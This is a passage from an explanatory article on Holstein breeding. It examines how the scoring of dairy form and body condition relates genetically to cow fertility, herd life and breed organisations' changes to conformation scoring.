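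Dechow checked how excluding 11 of the 29 classifiers' scores affected the results, because the exclusion could look like choosing convenient data. The genetic correlation between condition scores with and without the suspect classifiers was 0.995, and heritability rose from 0.14 to 0.19 without them. The suspect scores were evidently a noisier measure of the same trait, so dropping them made the estimates more precise without changing which families of cows counted as thin.

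Dechow and colleagues then matched the classifiers' scores with the agriculture department's milk and calving records. They kept one record per cow and included only cows whose fathers had at least 20 daughters in the data. They discarded intervals of less than 25 days and counted any interval over 250 days as 250, so that a few cows that took a year to conceive would not skew the result. The final set had 159,700 cows sired by 1,165 bulls, and nearly three-quarters of the cows were in their first lactation. Two of the five authors worked for Holstein Association USA, which supplied the scores and helped pay for the study.

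The table gives the correlations. The last column compares the cows' own records, which reflect feeding, luck and illness as well as inheritance.

| Pair of traits | Genetic correlation | Genetic correlation at equal milk yield | Correlation between cows' own records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy form and body condition | −0.73 | −0.71 | −0.45 |
| Dairy form and milk yield | 0.49 | | 0.42 |
| Body condition and milk yield | −0.25 | | −0.17 |
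| Dairy form and days open | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Body condition and days open | −0.30 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| Milk yield and days open | 0.38 | | 0.15 |

The standard errors of the genetic correlations were between 0.02 and 0.06, far smaller than in the disease studies, so chance is not a plausible explanation for them. Dairy form had a closer genetic link with days open than milk yield did, and most of that link remained among cows of equal yield.

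European studies put the genetic standard deviation of calving interval at 7 to 9 days. If it is 8 days in American cows, breeders who raise dairy form by one genetic standard deviation should expect 0.48 × 8, or about 4, more days open. If they hold milk yield constant, they should expect 0.38 × 8, or about 3. American evaluators express fertility as a pregnancy rate, which the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding's *Daughter Pregnancy Rate (DPR)* (2026) defines as the percentage of non-pregnant cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. In the evaluators' original formula, four more days open lower a cow's pregnancy rate by one percentage point.

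A farmer could not have spotted the genetic link between dairy form and days open by looking over the herd. The correlation between a cow's own dairy form and her own days open was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation. The genetic correlation was much stronger, at 0.48, but days open had a heritability of only 0.04, so inheritance has little influence on how long any one cow takes to conceive. With a heritability of 0.25 for dairy form, the genetic correlation by itself would produce a correlation of 0.48 × √(0.25 × 0.04), or about 0.05, between the cows' own records. The link becomes visible only when researchers average over many daughters of each bull.

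*Heritability and correlations for body condition score and dairy form* (2004), a companion paper from the same group, suggests that classifiers can detect an inherited tendency even though most see a cow only once, on one day of one lactation. Families that are thin early on are mostly still thin later. The genetic correlation between the first day of the first lactation and the end of the third was 0.77 for body condition and 0.60 for dairy form. Between the ages of 30 and 50 months, it was 0.94 for both.

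### Why the condition score added nothing

Dairy form and body condition have a genetic correlation of −0.73, so they share about half of their inherited variation, and one of them might be redundant. If condition were related to days open only through its overlap with dairy form, its expected correlation with days open would be −0.73 × 0.48, or −0.35. The actual correlation was −0.30, so condition explained nothing beyond what dairy form did. If dairy form were instead related to days open only through its overlap with condition, its expected correlation would be −0.73 × −0.30, or 0.22, which is less than half the actual 0.48.

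Dechow and colleagues tested this by adding each cow's score for one trait to the analysis of the other. The genetic correlation between condition and days open fell to zero after they adjusted for dairy form. The correlation between dairy form and days open was still 0.40 after they adjusted for condition. A breeder who knew how angular a bull's daughters were would have learned nothing more about their fertility from their condition scores.

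This is the opposite of what would be expected if fat reserves are what matters, because the condition score is supposed to measure them. Dechow and colleagues attributed it to classifiers judging the thinness of the whole cow, not only her ribs. Dairy form may therefore have reflected her total fat, including internal fat, more closely than the condition score did. If so, the association had for years been recording a good measure of thinness as dairy form and giving thinner cows higher scores.

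The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure the cows' fat directly, and the British figures do not clearly support it. Dechow and colleagues quote a correlation of −0.40 between condition and calving interval from Pryce's paper, slightly weaker than the 0.47 for angularity. Pryce's abstract gives −0.49, which would make the two traits about equally good predictors of calving interval.

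American condition scores may also have been flawed. They had a genetic correlation of 0.69 with strength, the trait for width and substance of the body. Fatter cows do look wider, as Dechow points out, but classifiers new to the task may also have mistaken broad cows for fat ones. A shared habit of scoring wide cows as fat would weaken a genetic correlation and make dairy form look better by comparison. Random scoring errors don't have this effect, because the method separates them from the inherited part.

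Dairy form was useful for predicting fertility, especially in young bulls. Days open has such a low heritability that ten daughters' records account for only 10 ÷ (10 + 99), or 9 percent, of the inherited differences between bulls. Ten daughters' dairy form scores account for 10 ÷ (10 + 15), or 40 percent, of the inherited differences in dairy form. Multiplying that by the square of the 0.48 genetic correlation between the two traits, or 23 percent, shows that the scores also account for 9 percent of the inherited differences in days open. With fewer than ten daughters, Dechow and colleagues could therefore predict a bull's fertility better from how angular his daughters were than from how soon they conceived. With 200 daughters, the direct records accounted for 67 percent, compared with 21 percent for dairy form, 14 percent for milk yield and 8 percent for body condition.

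For 19 bulls that had recently come into use, adding dairy form to the fertility evaluation raised its average reliability from 0.44 to 0.50. Adding body condition instead raised it by only 0.02.

### Late heats or failed inseminations

Days open has two parts, the wait until the first insemination and the time from then until the cow conceives. Dechow and colleagues compared studies from several countries and found that thinness affected mainly the first part. Genetic correlations with condition ranged from −0.37 to −0.76 for days to first insemination and from −0.03 to −0.42 for the number of inseminations a cow needed.

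The strongest figure comes from Royal and colleagues (2002) in Britain, who tested milk for progesterone, a hormone that shows when a cow's ovaries have started working again after calving. The genetic correlation between body condition and the time this took was −0.84. This measure has an advantage over days open because farmers' decisions have little effect on it, whereas days open depends partly on when the farmer chooses to start inseminating.

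Farmers have a good reason to wait before inseminating cows that have calved. In herds that Dechow studied, cows first inseminated 25 days after calving needed nearly four inseminations for each pregnancy, while those first inseminated at 175 days needed fewer than two. If owners wait longer with their best milkers, which lose less by calving late, these cows will have more days open without being less fertile. The Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding changed its fertility evaluation in August 2026 to allow for herds' different waiting periods.

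In a 1990 American experiment by Harrison and colleagues, cows bred for high yield did not ovulate significantly later after calving than average cows, but they first showed visible heat at 66 days instead of 43. A farmer who relied on seeing heat to time breeding would have had to wait about three weeks longer to breed the high-yield cows.

In later Canadian data, cows from families that scored high for dairy strength tended to be first inseminated later and also to take longer to conceive after that. In *Genetic correlations among selected traits in Canadian Holsteins*, Martin, Baes and colleagues (2019) found that a composite score for dairy strength had a genetic correlation of 0.35 with the time to first insemination and 0.40 with the time from first insemination to conception.

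Dechow also used condition scores recorded by farmers to study whether feeding could make up for inherited thinness. Cows that were fatter at calving because of feeding and management lost more condition in the following weeks, while those that were fatter because of their breeding lost less. An angular cow fattened before calving may therefore lose much of the extra flesh just when she needs it. Dechow thought the recommended condition at calving might have to change as the breed became thinner.

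### The thinnest cows

Fertility need not change linearly with body condition. Going from fat to moderate condition may not reduce a cow's fertility, but going from thin to very thin may stop her from ovulating. Italian geneticists tested this with 16,324 Brown Swiss cows in 1,413 herds in the Alps. They adjusted the condition scores for season and stage of lactation, then labelled cows more than one standard deviation below the average as thin and those more than one above it as fat. Each group contained roughly a sixth of the cows. On the five-point scale, the thin cows averaged 2.7 and the fat ones 3.6.

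The researchers then treated "thin" and "fat" as traits a bull could pass on, and calculated their genetic correlations with the number of days from calving to conception.

| Trait in the first lactation | Days to conception, first lactation | Days to conception, second lactation |
|---|---|---|
| Body condition score | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| Being a thin cow | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Being a fat cow | −0.09 | −0.30 |

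In the first lactation, the label "thin" was a fairly good guide to fertility, whereas the ordinary condition score was a poor one. Bulls that sired many thin cows had daughters that took longer to conceive, but siring many fat cows made little difference. The researchers concluded that inherited thinness does more harm than inherited fatness, and that the well-known problems of fat cows come mostly from feeding and management.

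These figures are limited evidence about American Holsteins because they come from another breed, whose average cow was in better condition than the thin Holsteins in the ovulation study by Lopez and colleagues. Differences between the people who scored the cows accounted for 24 percent of the variation in condition scores. The thin label also had a genetic correlation of 0.62 with milk yield, and the researchers did not adjust the fertility results for yield, so some of the apparent effect of thinness may be due to milk yield.

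If the pattern holds in Holsteins, it could help explain why dairy form was a better predictor than the condition score in America. Dechow and colleagues assumed a straight-line effect when they adjusted for condition. That would remove too little of the harm among the thinnest cows, and the rest would appear as an effect of dairy form, which is closely related to thinness.

Under this pattern, selecting for leaner cows would also do more harm over time. It does little damage while most cows carry plenty of flesh, but as the average falls, each further step moves more cows into the range where fertility drops. The judging manuals' phrases for dairy character set no upper limit, so they give students no reason to stop favoring leaner cows before that point.

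### The final score and body condition

In Dechow's data, cows with high final scores were very slightly fatter than cows with low ones. The genetic correlation between final score and body condition was 0.08, and the correlation between the cows' own scores was 0.06. If classifiers gave credit for thinness, the high-scoring cows should have been thinner.

The other traits show how this could happen. Dairy form and strength both raised the final score, but they had opposite links with fatness.

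| Genetic correlation with | Dairy form | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Body condition | −0.72 | 0.69 |
| Each other | −0.11 | −0.11 |

A regression on dairy form and strength shows how much the final score rises with each trait when the other stays the same. The weight is (0.34 + 0.11 × 0.42) ÷ (1 − 0.11²), or 0.39, for dairy form and (0.42 + 0.11 × 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.11²), or 0.46, for strength. Multiplying each weight by that trait's correlation with body condition gives 0.39 × −0.72 = −0.28 for dairy form and 0.46 × 0.69 = 0.32 for strength. The sum is 0.04, close to the actual correlation of 0.08 between final score and body condition. The final score rewarded both an angular look, which favoured thin cows, and a strong body, which favoured fat ones, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

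The calculation assumes that the rest of the final score has no genetic correlation with fatness, but in first-lactation cows, condition had genetic correlations of 0.10 with the overall udder score and 0.19 with the score for feet and legs. These small positive correlations may account for the difference between 0.04 and 0.08. The calculation also leaves out stature, which had a correlation of 0.56 with final score. Including it changes the weights to 0.28 for dairy form, 0.37 for stature and 0.18 for strength, and the expected correlation with condition to 0.02, which is still near zero.

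Classification as a whole did not reward thin cows, at least between 1997 and 2000. Choosing bulls by PTAT, which rests on the final score, would not have made a herd thinner, but choosing them for dairy form or by the association's dairy composite would have. The composite had a genetic correlation of −0.75 with body condition in first-lactation cows. Defenders of the score card had argued that judges always rewarded strength as well as sharpness, and in classification the strength did offset the effect of sharpness on fatness.

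It is less clear whether strength also protected fertility. In the American data, body condition did not improve the prediction of days open once dairy form was known, so the extra flesh that came with strength may not have helped cows conceive. If the final score affects days open only through dairy form, the expected correlation between the two is 0.34 × 0.48, or 0.16. With a genetic standard deviation of 8 days, each standard deviation of final score would add about 1.3 days open, about a third of the increase expected from selecting for dairy form alone.

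South African results also give little reason to think that a strong frame helps fertility. Makgahlela, Mostert and Banga (2009), in *Genetic relationships between calving interval and linear type traits*, analysed 30,503 Holsteins. The genetic correlation with calving interval was 0.32 for angularity, 0.31 for height and 0.51 for depth of body, so the tall, deep body that classifiers also liked went with longer calving intervals. For width of chest, the main sign of strength, the correlation was 0.07 with a standard error of 0.14, which shows no clear link. Pryce and others had found only weak links between body size and calving interval in Britain, so the South African result for tall, deep cows may not hold everywhere.

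### Milk yield or the look

Many people in the industry would blame rising milk production for the decline in fertility. According to UW–Madison Extension (2023), milk production per cow has risen steadily for 60 years, about 60 percent of the progress is genetic, and for decades fertility fell as production rose. Abdallah and McDaniel estimated that selection for yield in five experimental herds in North Carolina added 1.1 days open a year between 1980 and 1993, or about two weeks in all. Selection for milk also made cows more angular in the experimental herd that Dechow cited. On this view, the angular look is only a sign that a cow gives a lot of milk, and fertility would have declined even if judges had never rewarded it.

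Dechow and colleagues tested how much of the link between milk yield and days open depended on dairy form. The genetic correlation between milk yield and days open was 0.38, so milk yield accounted for 14.4 percent (0.38²) of the inherited differences in days open. After they adjusted for dairy form, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the share to 4.8 percent. They concluded that most of the unfavourable relationship was probably due to the higher dairy form of high-yielding cows. Adjusting for milk yield reduced dairy form's share less, from 23 percent to 14 percent.

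Their word "majority" depends on squaring the correlations. The share of variation fell by two-thirds, but the correlation fell only from 0.38 to 0.22, or by about two-fifths. When breeders select for milk, the expected change in days open is proportional to the correlation, not its square. By that measure, more than half of the increase in days open would remain even if dairy form stayed the same.

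A more basic difficulty is that the correlations cannot distinguish between two explanations. One is that genes for high yield make a cow draw on her fat, and that losing fat both makes her look angular and delays her next heat. Milk would then be the cause of the whole chain, but adjusting for dairy form would still shrink milk's correlation with days open, because it removes one of the steps by which milk reduces fertility. The other is that some genes make cows lean whatever their yield, and that breeders spread these genes by preferring lean cows. The adjustment would then shrink the correlation by the same amount. Both explanations may be partly true.

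Dechow combines these explanations. He opens the dissertation by saying that health and reproduction declined in response to selection for yield, and he treats thinness as part of how that happened. The result at equal yield, 0.38, still shows that milk yield cannot be the full explanation. Some families are more angular than their milk yield requires, and their daughters conceive later.

The correlation for milk may also be too high for reasons unrelated to fertility, since cows that aren't pregnant tend to give more milk and some owners choose to delay breeding. Martin and colleagues note that other researchers have criticised the supposed conflict between milk and fertility because the analyses omit such physiological and management factors. The ovulation figures from Lopez and colleagues also suggest that body condition, rather than yield, affects fertility.

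Other countries' results differ on which trait matters more.

| Holsteins | Measure of the look | Its genetic correlation with slow conception | The same for milk yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, Pryce | Angularity | 0.47 | 0.56 to 0.61 (milk, fat and protein) |
| United States, Dechow and colleagues | Dairy form | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Canada, Martin and colleagues | Dairy strength | 0.47 | 0.18 |

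The correlations with appearance are almost identical, while those with milk vary widely, which is some evidence that the link with appearance is more dependable. But the Canadian score combines several body traits, so angularity may not account for all of its correlation. Martin and colleagues also kept only cows with a record for every trait except the health traits. This excluded cows that farmers had culled for failing to conceive, which could have distorted both Canadian correlations.

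By a rough estimate, selecting for the classifiers' final score reduced fertility less than half as much as selecting equally hard for milk. Milk yield and final score both had a heritability of about 0.25 in the American data, so equally hard selection would change them equally fast in genetic standard deviations. For each standard deviation, selecting for milk would add about 3 days open (0.38 × 8), and selecting for final score about 1.3. Selecting for dairy form alone would add nearly 4, so breeders who chose bulls specifically for their angular daughters would have lost more fertility than they did by selecting for milk.

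Breeders can improve milk yield and fertility at the same time. At a correlation of 0.38, many bulls still have daughters that are above average in both. American breeders improved both after they began selecting directly for pregnancy rate in 2003, according to Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*. Dechow and colleagues pointed out that breeders with accurate evaluations of milk yield could also select against dairy form without giving up milk.

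## Dairy form and how long cows last

If angular cows conceive later and fall ill more often, they should also leave the herd sooner, because farmers cull many cows for infertility and illness. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on disease and fertility. Studies in three countries found almost the same genetic correlation between an angular look and slow conception, but some studies of herd life found that angular cows leave earlier and others found that they leave later. The results depend largely on how researchers measured herd life and whose cows they studied.

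### True and functional herd life

Few dairy cows die of old age. The farmer decides when each one leaves the herd, and milk yield is a major factor in that decision. In *Selection for longevity in dairy cattle*, a Dutch thesis, Vollema (1998) cites Van Arendonk's calculation that it pays to keep a cow for eight years if she gives 30 percent more milk than the herd average, and for five months if she gives 30 percent less.

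True herd life is the time from a cow's first calving until she leaves the herd for any reason. Functional herd life is the same period adjusted for how much milk she gave compared with her herdmates. It is meant to show how well she avoids illness, infertility and other problems that force a farmer to cull her.

Suppose that angular cows stay in the herd one month longer than rounder cows but also give 1,000 kg more milk a year, and that farmers keep a cow four months longer for each extra 1,000 kg. Angular cows would then leave three months earlier than rounder cows with the same yield. Their true herd life would be slightly longer than average, but their functional herd life would be clearly shorter.

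The adjustment for milk yield is imperfect. Using a cow's yield in her last lactation may hide the effect of an illness that lowered it, while using her first lactation ignores how much she gave later. Farmers also inseminate a high-yielding cow more times before culling her, as Vollema points out, so yield affects even the culls that farmers attribute to infertility.

Trends in herd life are a poor guide to cows' health, because farmers also change how they cull for reasons unrelated to health. Vollema attributed a temporary drop in the herd life of Dutch black-and-white cows in the 1980s to milk quotas and the switch to Holsteins. According to Ag Proud's *Why do cows leave the milking herd earlier than in the past*, American farmers kept Holsteins born in 2016 for 28.4 months, six months less than those born in 1975, although the later cows were genetically capable of staying much longer.

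### American Holsteins born before 1983

Short and Lawlor's 1992 study of conformation, milk yield and herd life covered registered Holsteins, which have recorded pedigrees, and ordinary ones, called grade cows. *Use of Linear Type and Production Data to Supplement Early Predicted Transmitting* (Weigel, Lawlor and colleagues, 1998) reused the data for 125,887 cows born before 1983, so that every cow could have reached age seven. The table shows genetic correlations with true herd life.

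| Trait | Genetic correlation with true herd life |
|---|---|
| Milk fat yield | 0.46 |
| Milk yield | 0.43 |
| Dairy form | 0.41 |
| Rear udder height | 0.32 |
| Fore udder | 0.29 |
| Udder depth | 0.24 |
| Foot angle | 0.07 |
| Stature | 0.05 |
| Body depth | −0.07 |
| Strength | −0.13 |

Dairy form was more closely linked to a long life than any other type trait. The 2009 score card merged dairy character with body capacity partly to reward cows that last, but in these data broad, strong cows left the herd slightly earlier.

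Milk yield accounts for part of the correlation between dairy form and herd life. Short and Lawlor found a genetic correlation of 0.54 between dairy form and milk yield, according to *Genetic Parameters for Functional Longevity, Type Traits, and Production in the Serbian* (Djedović, Vukasinovic and colleagues, 2023). Milk yield had a correlation of 0.43 with herd life, so if dairy form were related to herd life only through milk, their correlation would be 0.54 × 0.43, or 0.23, instead of 0.41. Among bulls of equal merit for milk, the correlation between dairy form and herd life works out at (0.41 − 0.23) ÷ √((1 − 0.54²) × (1 − 0.43²)), which is also about 0.23.

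This is a rough substitute for a correlation with functional herd life, which researchers calculate by adjusting for the cow's own yield rather than her inherited merit. But it suggests that milk alone did not hide a harmful effect of dairy form in these herds, because angular cows stayed somewhat longer than their milk would explain.

One possible reason is that angular cows tend to have good udders. Djedović and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which angularity had genetic correlations of 0.35 to 0.75 with udder traits. The age of the data may also matter. The Italian work on Brown Swiss cows suggested that thinness harms fertility mainly in the thinnest animals, so leanness may have done less damage in cows born before 1983 than it does today.

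The finding affected how the agriculture department evaluated bulls. In January 1994 the department began to publish evaluations of bulls for their daughters' productive life, a measure of herd life not adjusted for milk. Young bulls had few daughters old enough to have been culled, so from July 1994 the department supplemented these records with a prediction from milk, fat and 14 linear traits. Dairy form had a weight of 0.57 in the formula, so a young bull with angular daughters received a better evaluation for productive life, other things being equal.

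Weigel and colleagues warned against reading much into that weight, because several of the traits overlap so closely that their weights become unstable. When they cut the formula to ten traits, it predicted herd life almost as well. The weight for dairy form fell to 0.026, compared with 0.432 for udder depth, so dairy form added almost nothing to a formula that already included milk, fat and udder shape.

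### Herds whose owners cared about looks

Angular cows may also have stayed longer because owners of registered cows chose to keep them. These owners earn money from breeding stock as well as milk, so they have a reason to keep cows that score well. A trait that raises the score will then appear to lengthen life even if it does nothing for the cow's health. Registered animals made up 63 percent of the cows that Weigel and colleagues studied.

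Short and Lawlor's results show that herd life was partly a different trait in registered and grade cows, so a bull whose registered daughters lasted well did not always have grade daughters that did. Vollema reports that the genetic correlation between herd life in the two groups was below 0.5 for every measure Short and Lawlor used. When they included only bulls with fairly reliable evaluations, the correlations rose, but to no more than 0.67.

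A 1986 study by Van Doormaal and colleagues, which Vollema also reviews, is more informative about the angular look. The researchers divided herds into three groups and tested which conformation traits were associated with how many of a bull's daughters survived to a given age.

| Type of herd | Traits most closely associated with survival | Variation in survival accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| "Milkers" | None | Not significant |
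| "Milkers" who paid attention to conformation | Dairy character, feet and legs, udder | 4 to 12% |
| "Breeders" | Dairy character, general appearance, final class, udder, rump | 17 to 24% |

Dairy character was associated with survival only in herds whose owners cared about conformation. If a lean build made cows much more or less healthy, it should also have affected survival in herds whose owners cared only about milk. The most likely explanation is that owners who admired dairy character kept the cows that had it.

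In Britain, Brotherstone and Hill similarly found that milk production accounted for 2.6 percent of the variation in whether registered cows survived their third lactation. Adding the total conformation score raised this to 5.1 percent, but adding all the linear traits as well raised it only to 5.3 percent. The owners may have been responding to the total score itself.

Some studies found little or no difference between the two kinds of herd. Brotherstone and Hill found no evidence that the relationship between conformation and survival differed between registered and grade cows. Rogers and colleagues found no considerable difference in American Jerseys either.

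The same problem affects Holstein Association USA's *A Million Reasons Why Conformation Matters Study* (2022), which has data on 937,603 cows in 5,496 herds. For dairy form and other traits, the association compared the percentage of cows in each quarter of the scores that were still in the herd at age six. It did not adjust these percentages for milk yield, and the owners knew the scores. A higher survival rate among angular cows would therefore not show that their build had helped them.

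### Survival at equal milk yield

*Analysis of the relationship between type traits and functional survival in US Holstein cattle* (Caraviello, Weigel and Gianola, 2004) used survival analysis, which is better suited to the question. This method estimates a cow's risk of being culled at each point in her life and can include cows still in the herd. The study covered 891,524 cows that first calved between 1993 and 2000, and adjusted for fat and protein yield.

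Cows' survival was associated with udder depth, front udder attachment, udder cleft and the set of the hind legs in all nine regions of the country, but the importance of dairy form varied by region. An angular cow may do well where feed is plentiful and badly where heat or poor feed makes it harder for her to eat enough, though regional differences in farmers' tastes could also explain the variation. Either way, a single national figure for dairy form could mislead farmers in some regions.

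In Serbia, angular cows left the herd slightly earlier. Djedović and colleagues analysed records of 32,512 Holsteins that calved between 1981 and 2015, though some lacked a conformation score or a complete life record. They adjusted the longevity measures for each cow's first-lactation yield relative to her herd, so the measures are closer to functional herd life than to true herd life.

| Genetic correlation with | Length of productive life | Number of lactations | Lifetime milk |
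|---|---|---|---|
| Udder depth (a high score means a shallow udder) | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Fore udder attachment | 0.17 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Foot angle | −0.12 | −0.02 | 0.06 |
| Angularity | −0.16 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Stature | −0.27 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Chest width | −0.27 | −0.05 | −0.02 |

The genetic standard deviation of productive life was about 160 days, and the average productive life was 1,292 days. If breeders raised angularity by one genetic standard deviation, they should expect cows to leave the herd about 26 days earlier (0.16 × 160). The same change in udder depth would add about 61 days. Angular cows gave slightly more milk over their lives, so a farmer might not have seen their shorter stay as a loss.

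Height may explain the Serbian result. Angularity had a genetic correlation of 0.69 with stature, and taller cows tended to leave earlier (stature had a correlation of −0.27 with productive life). If angularity were related to productive life only through height, the expected correlation would be 0.69 × −0.27, or −0.19, slightly stronger than the actual −0.16. Among cows of equal height, angularity would therefore have almost no link with how long they stayed.

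Djedović and colleagues cite other studies with conflicting results. Strapák and colleagues found a weak positive correlation of 0.14 between angularity and functional longevity, while Wasana and colleagues found negative correlations between length of productive life and all the body traits they examined, including dairy character.

The review *Analysis of Longevity Traits in Holstein Cattle* (Hu, Mu and colleagues, 2021) does little to settle the matter. It reports low to medium negative correlations between body traits and longevity but does not single out angularity. It also describes the link between udder traits and longevity as weak in one sentence and high in another.

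The review gives a genetic correlation of −0.98 between metabolic disease and productive life. If that is correct, Dechow's results for metabolic disease would imply a correlation of roughly −0.4 to −0.7 between dairy form and productive life, which would make angularity look very harmful. None of the estimates for dairy form or angularity given here is close to that range. The figure of −0.98 is probably too strong to apply generally, since farmers cull for many reasons besides metabolic disease.

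### Whether there is a best score

Correlations can miss the effect of a trait for which the middle is best, such as the set of the hind legs. Legs can be too straight or too bent, and the two effects can cancel out. Weigel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between leg set and herd life, but Caraviello and colleagues, whose method could also detect curved relationships, linked leg set with survival in every region.

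The same could be true of dairy form. A very tight, fleshy cow may be culled because she gives little milk, and a very angular one because she fails to conceive. The studies that tested for a curve disagree. According to Vollema's review, Foster and colleagues (1989) found a best score for stature, udder depth and rump width but only a straight-line relationship for "dairyness". Burke and Funk (1993) found a significant curve for every conformation trait. So it is unclear whether the risk of culling changes steadily with dairy form or is lowest at a middle score.

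Breed officials have nevertheless chosen an ideal for angularity. The Serbian scoring system, which follows international guidelines, runs from 1 to 9 and sets the ideal at 9, the most extreme score. Young cows already averaged 6.5, the highest average of all 18 traits. Norman (1996) argued that the best value for each trait should come from analysing accumulated records rather than from a standard a committee sets in advance. By that test, the Serbian records give no reason to aim for 9, at least if the goal is cows that last.

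### Large cows, udders and feet

Judges also rewarded height and size for a long time. In a Minnesota experiment, Leslie Hansen and colleagues (1999) compared Holsteins from a line selected for large body size with others from a line selected for small size. More of the large cows left the herd because of foot and leg problems. This is better evidence of cause than a correlation from farm records, because the researchers chose which cows to breed for size. However, the experiment tested size, and nobody in these studies bred separate lines for dairy form at equal milk yield.

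The Serbian results for stature and chest width fit the Minnesota experiment. Djedović and colleagues also cite Zavadilová and colleagues, who found that smaller, narrower cows had a lower risk of culling. These studies suggest that larger cows have shorter herd lives, although the Mississippi judging manual lists body size among the features genetically linked to a longer herd life.

The manual is right about udders. Cows with shallow, firmly attached udders tended to live longer in the American data, both before and after adjustment for yield, and in Serbia. A Quebec study by Schneider and colleagues found that udder traits and the overall conformation score had the greatest influence on the risk of culling. This is probably because a low-hanging udder is easier to injure and more prone to mastitis, as Weigel and colleagues note.

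The evidence for feet and legs is less consistent. Vollema concluded that they were among the most important factors in longevity, along with the udder and rump angle, and Caraviello and colleagues confirmed the importance of leg set. But the correlation between foot angle and herd life was only 0.07 in the older American data and −0.12 in Serbia. One of the propositions published with Vollema's thesis states that scoring the general mark for "type" is unnecessary.

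Conformation scores are most useful for young bulls. Boldman and colleagues studied grade cows and found that daughters' conformation predicted a bull's merit for herd life better than direct records did until the bull had more than about 75 daughters. These cows were not registered, so their owners had less reason to keep them for their looks. The department's combined evaluations of young bulls also predicted the same bulls' later ratings for productive life better than early culling records alone did.

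The gain in accuracy was small, however. For 851 young bulls, adding conformation and production raised the average reliability of the evaluation from 0.50 to 0.53. Using Short and Lawlor's figures, Visscher calculated that an index of milk and conformation was only 3.6 percent more accurate than one based on milk alone. Extension's *Genetic Improvement of Dairy Cow Longevity*, an advisory article for farmers, attributes a modest share of the differences in survival to conformation and recommends selecting directly on longevity, fertility and health.

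## Attempts to correct the scoring and the breeding goals

Selecting directly on fertility and health is one way to stop breeding cows that are too lean. Breed organisations have also redefined angularity, scored fatness separately and changed how much dairy form counts in their indexes.

### A new definition of angularity

The World Holstein Friesian Federation (WHFF) treated angularity as a secondary trait until 1996, when it became one of the standard traits for all members to score. The federation approved a new definition at a congress in Sydney in May 2000, according to WHFF's *History of Type Harmonisation or Linear Conformation Scoring*. WHFF's *International type evaluation of dairy cattle* (2005) describes the new wording as an attempt to answer critics who had questioned whether the trait was relevant.

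The definition of angularity used in 2005 did little to distinguish it from thinness. The angle and openness of the ribs made up 80 percent of the score, and bone quality made up the other 20 percent. A thinner cow's ribs would still look more open, because fat hides the gaps between them.

The federation defended the trait by pointing to its heritability of about 0.33, similar to that of milk production. This shows that classifiers were scoring something inherited, but not that breeders should want more of it. The federation also claimed a "very good" link with how long cows stay in the herd, citing Dutch data without explaining the calculation. Arie Hamoen, one of the scheme's founders, repeated the passage in the federation's 2016 progress report without the claim about herd life.

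By 2014 the definition of angularity had changed to the angle of the ribs and their spring, or arch, but classifiers in many countries kept scoring the distance between the ribs. In 2016 the federation explicitly excluded that distance, called openness, and told classifiers to score angularity independently of body condition, aiming for a correlation of zero between the two scores.

It is hard to tell how well this has worked. In Dechow's American data from 1997 to 2000, the correlation between cows' own scores for dairy form and condition was −0.45. In Italy, Battagin, Sartori and colleagues (2013), in *Genetic parameters for body condition score, locomotion, angularity, and production traits*, found a correlation of −0.24 between angularity and condition. By 2024 de Jong was giving −0.15 as the expected correlation. When squared, these correlations correspond to 20, 6 and 2 percent shared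 variation between the two scores. But the figures come from different places, and the last is the federation's expectation, not a measurement. A proper test would compare one country's scores before and after its classifiers changed their method.

When a country adopted the new definition, its evaluations matched other countries' less closely. The correlation between Dutch and foreign evaluations of angularity fell from 0.78 in 2012 to 0.63 in 2014. Germany and the Netherlands later removed all scores made under the old definition from their evaluations, and their correlations with other countries dropped sharply. Interbull, which combines national evaluations, uses these correlations to predict how a bull tested in one country will rank in another. The federation's working group wanted every country to remove its old scores, but the federation's council let each country decide.

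Members also disagreed about the name. De Jong reports that at a 2018 workshop, "dairy capacity" got more votes than the plainer "spring and angle of ribs". Supporters of "dairy capacity" thought that a roomier chest meant more milk. In 2022 the federation settled on "rib structure" as a neutral name, and ICAR's *Conformation recording Appendix 1* (2023) adopted it. ICAR's earlier *Standard Trait Definition for Dairy Cattle* (2021) had combined the new definition with the old scale, which ran from close ribs and coarse bone to open ribs and flat bone.

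The new definition also applies only to the linear trait. In 2004 the federation's general assembly had agreed that members should give cows at least four overall marks for desirability, including one for dairy character. American and Canadian classifiers still don't use the federation's definition, even for the linear trait.

### Scoring fatness separately

If classifiers score body condition separately, breeders don't have to infer it from dairy form. In 2016, nine of the 24 countries or groups of countries in Interbull's conformation evaluation supplied no figures for body condition. Slovenia, Estonia, Hungary and Poland have since started supplying them. In 2022, de Jong listed only Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and the United States as not supplying them, leaving about 20 that did, including Canada and the main dairy countries of Europe.

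Countries also agree more closely on condition than on angularity. De Jong reports that the average correlation between countries for condition rose from 0.77 in 2010 to 0.88 in December 2025, while the correlation for angularity fell from 0.75 to 0.71.

Holstein Association USA still treats body condition as a research trait but dairy form as a primary trait. American breeders can therefore more easily find out how angular a bull's daughters are than how fat they are.

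In Wallonia, the French-speaking south of Belgium, the staff who record milk yields began scoring body condition every month in selected herds in 2006. They average about six scores per cow in each lactation, whereas most classifiers see a cow only once, so their scores show how much flesh she loses after calving and when she regains it. In *Genetic Evaluation for Body Condition Score in the Walloon Region of Belgium* (2010), Bastin, Gillon and colleagues used these scores to compare seven ways of rating bulls and cows for condition. The most useful for fertility was the lowest point a cow reached in each lactation, averaged over her first three lactations. Bastin and colleagues calculated that selecting on this figure would raise the pregnancy rate by 0.981 percentage points, compared with 0.985 for selecting on pregnancy rate itself.

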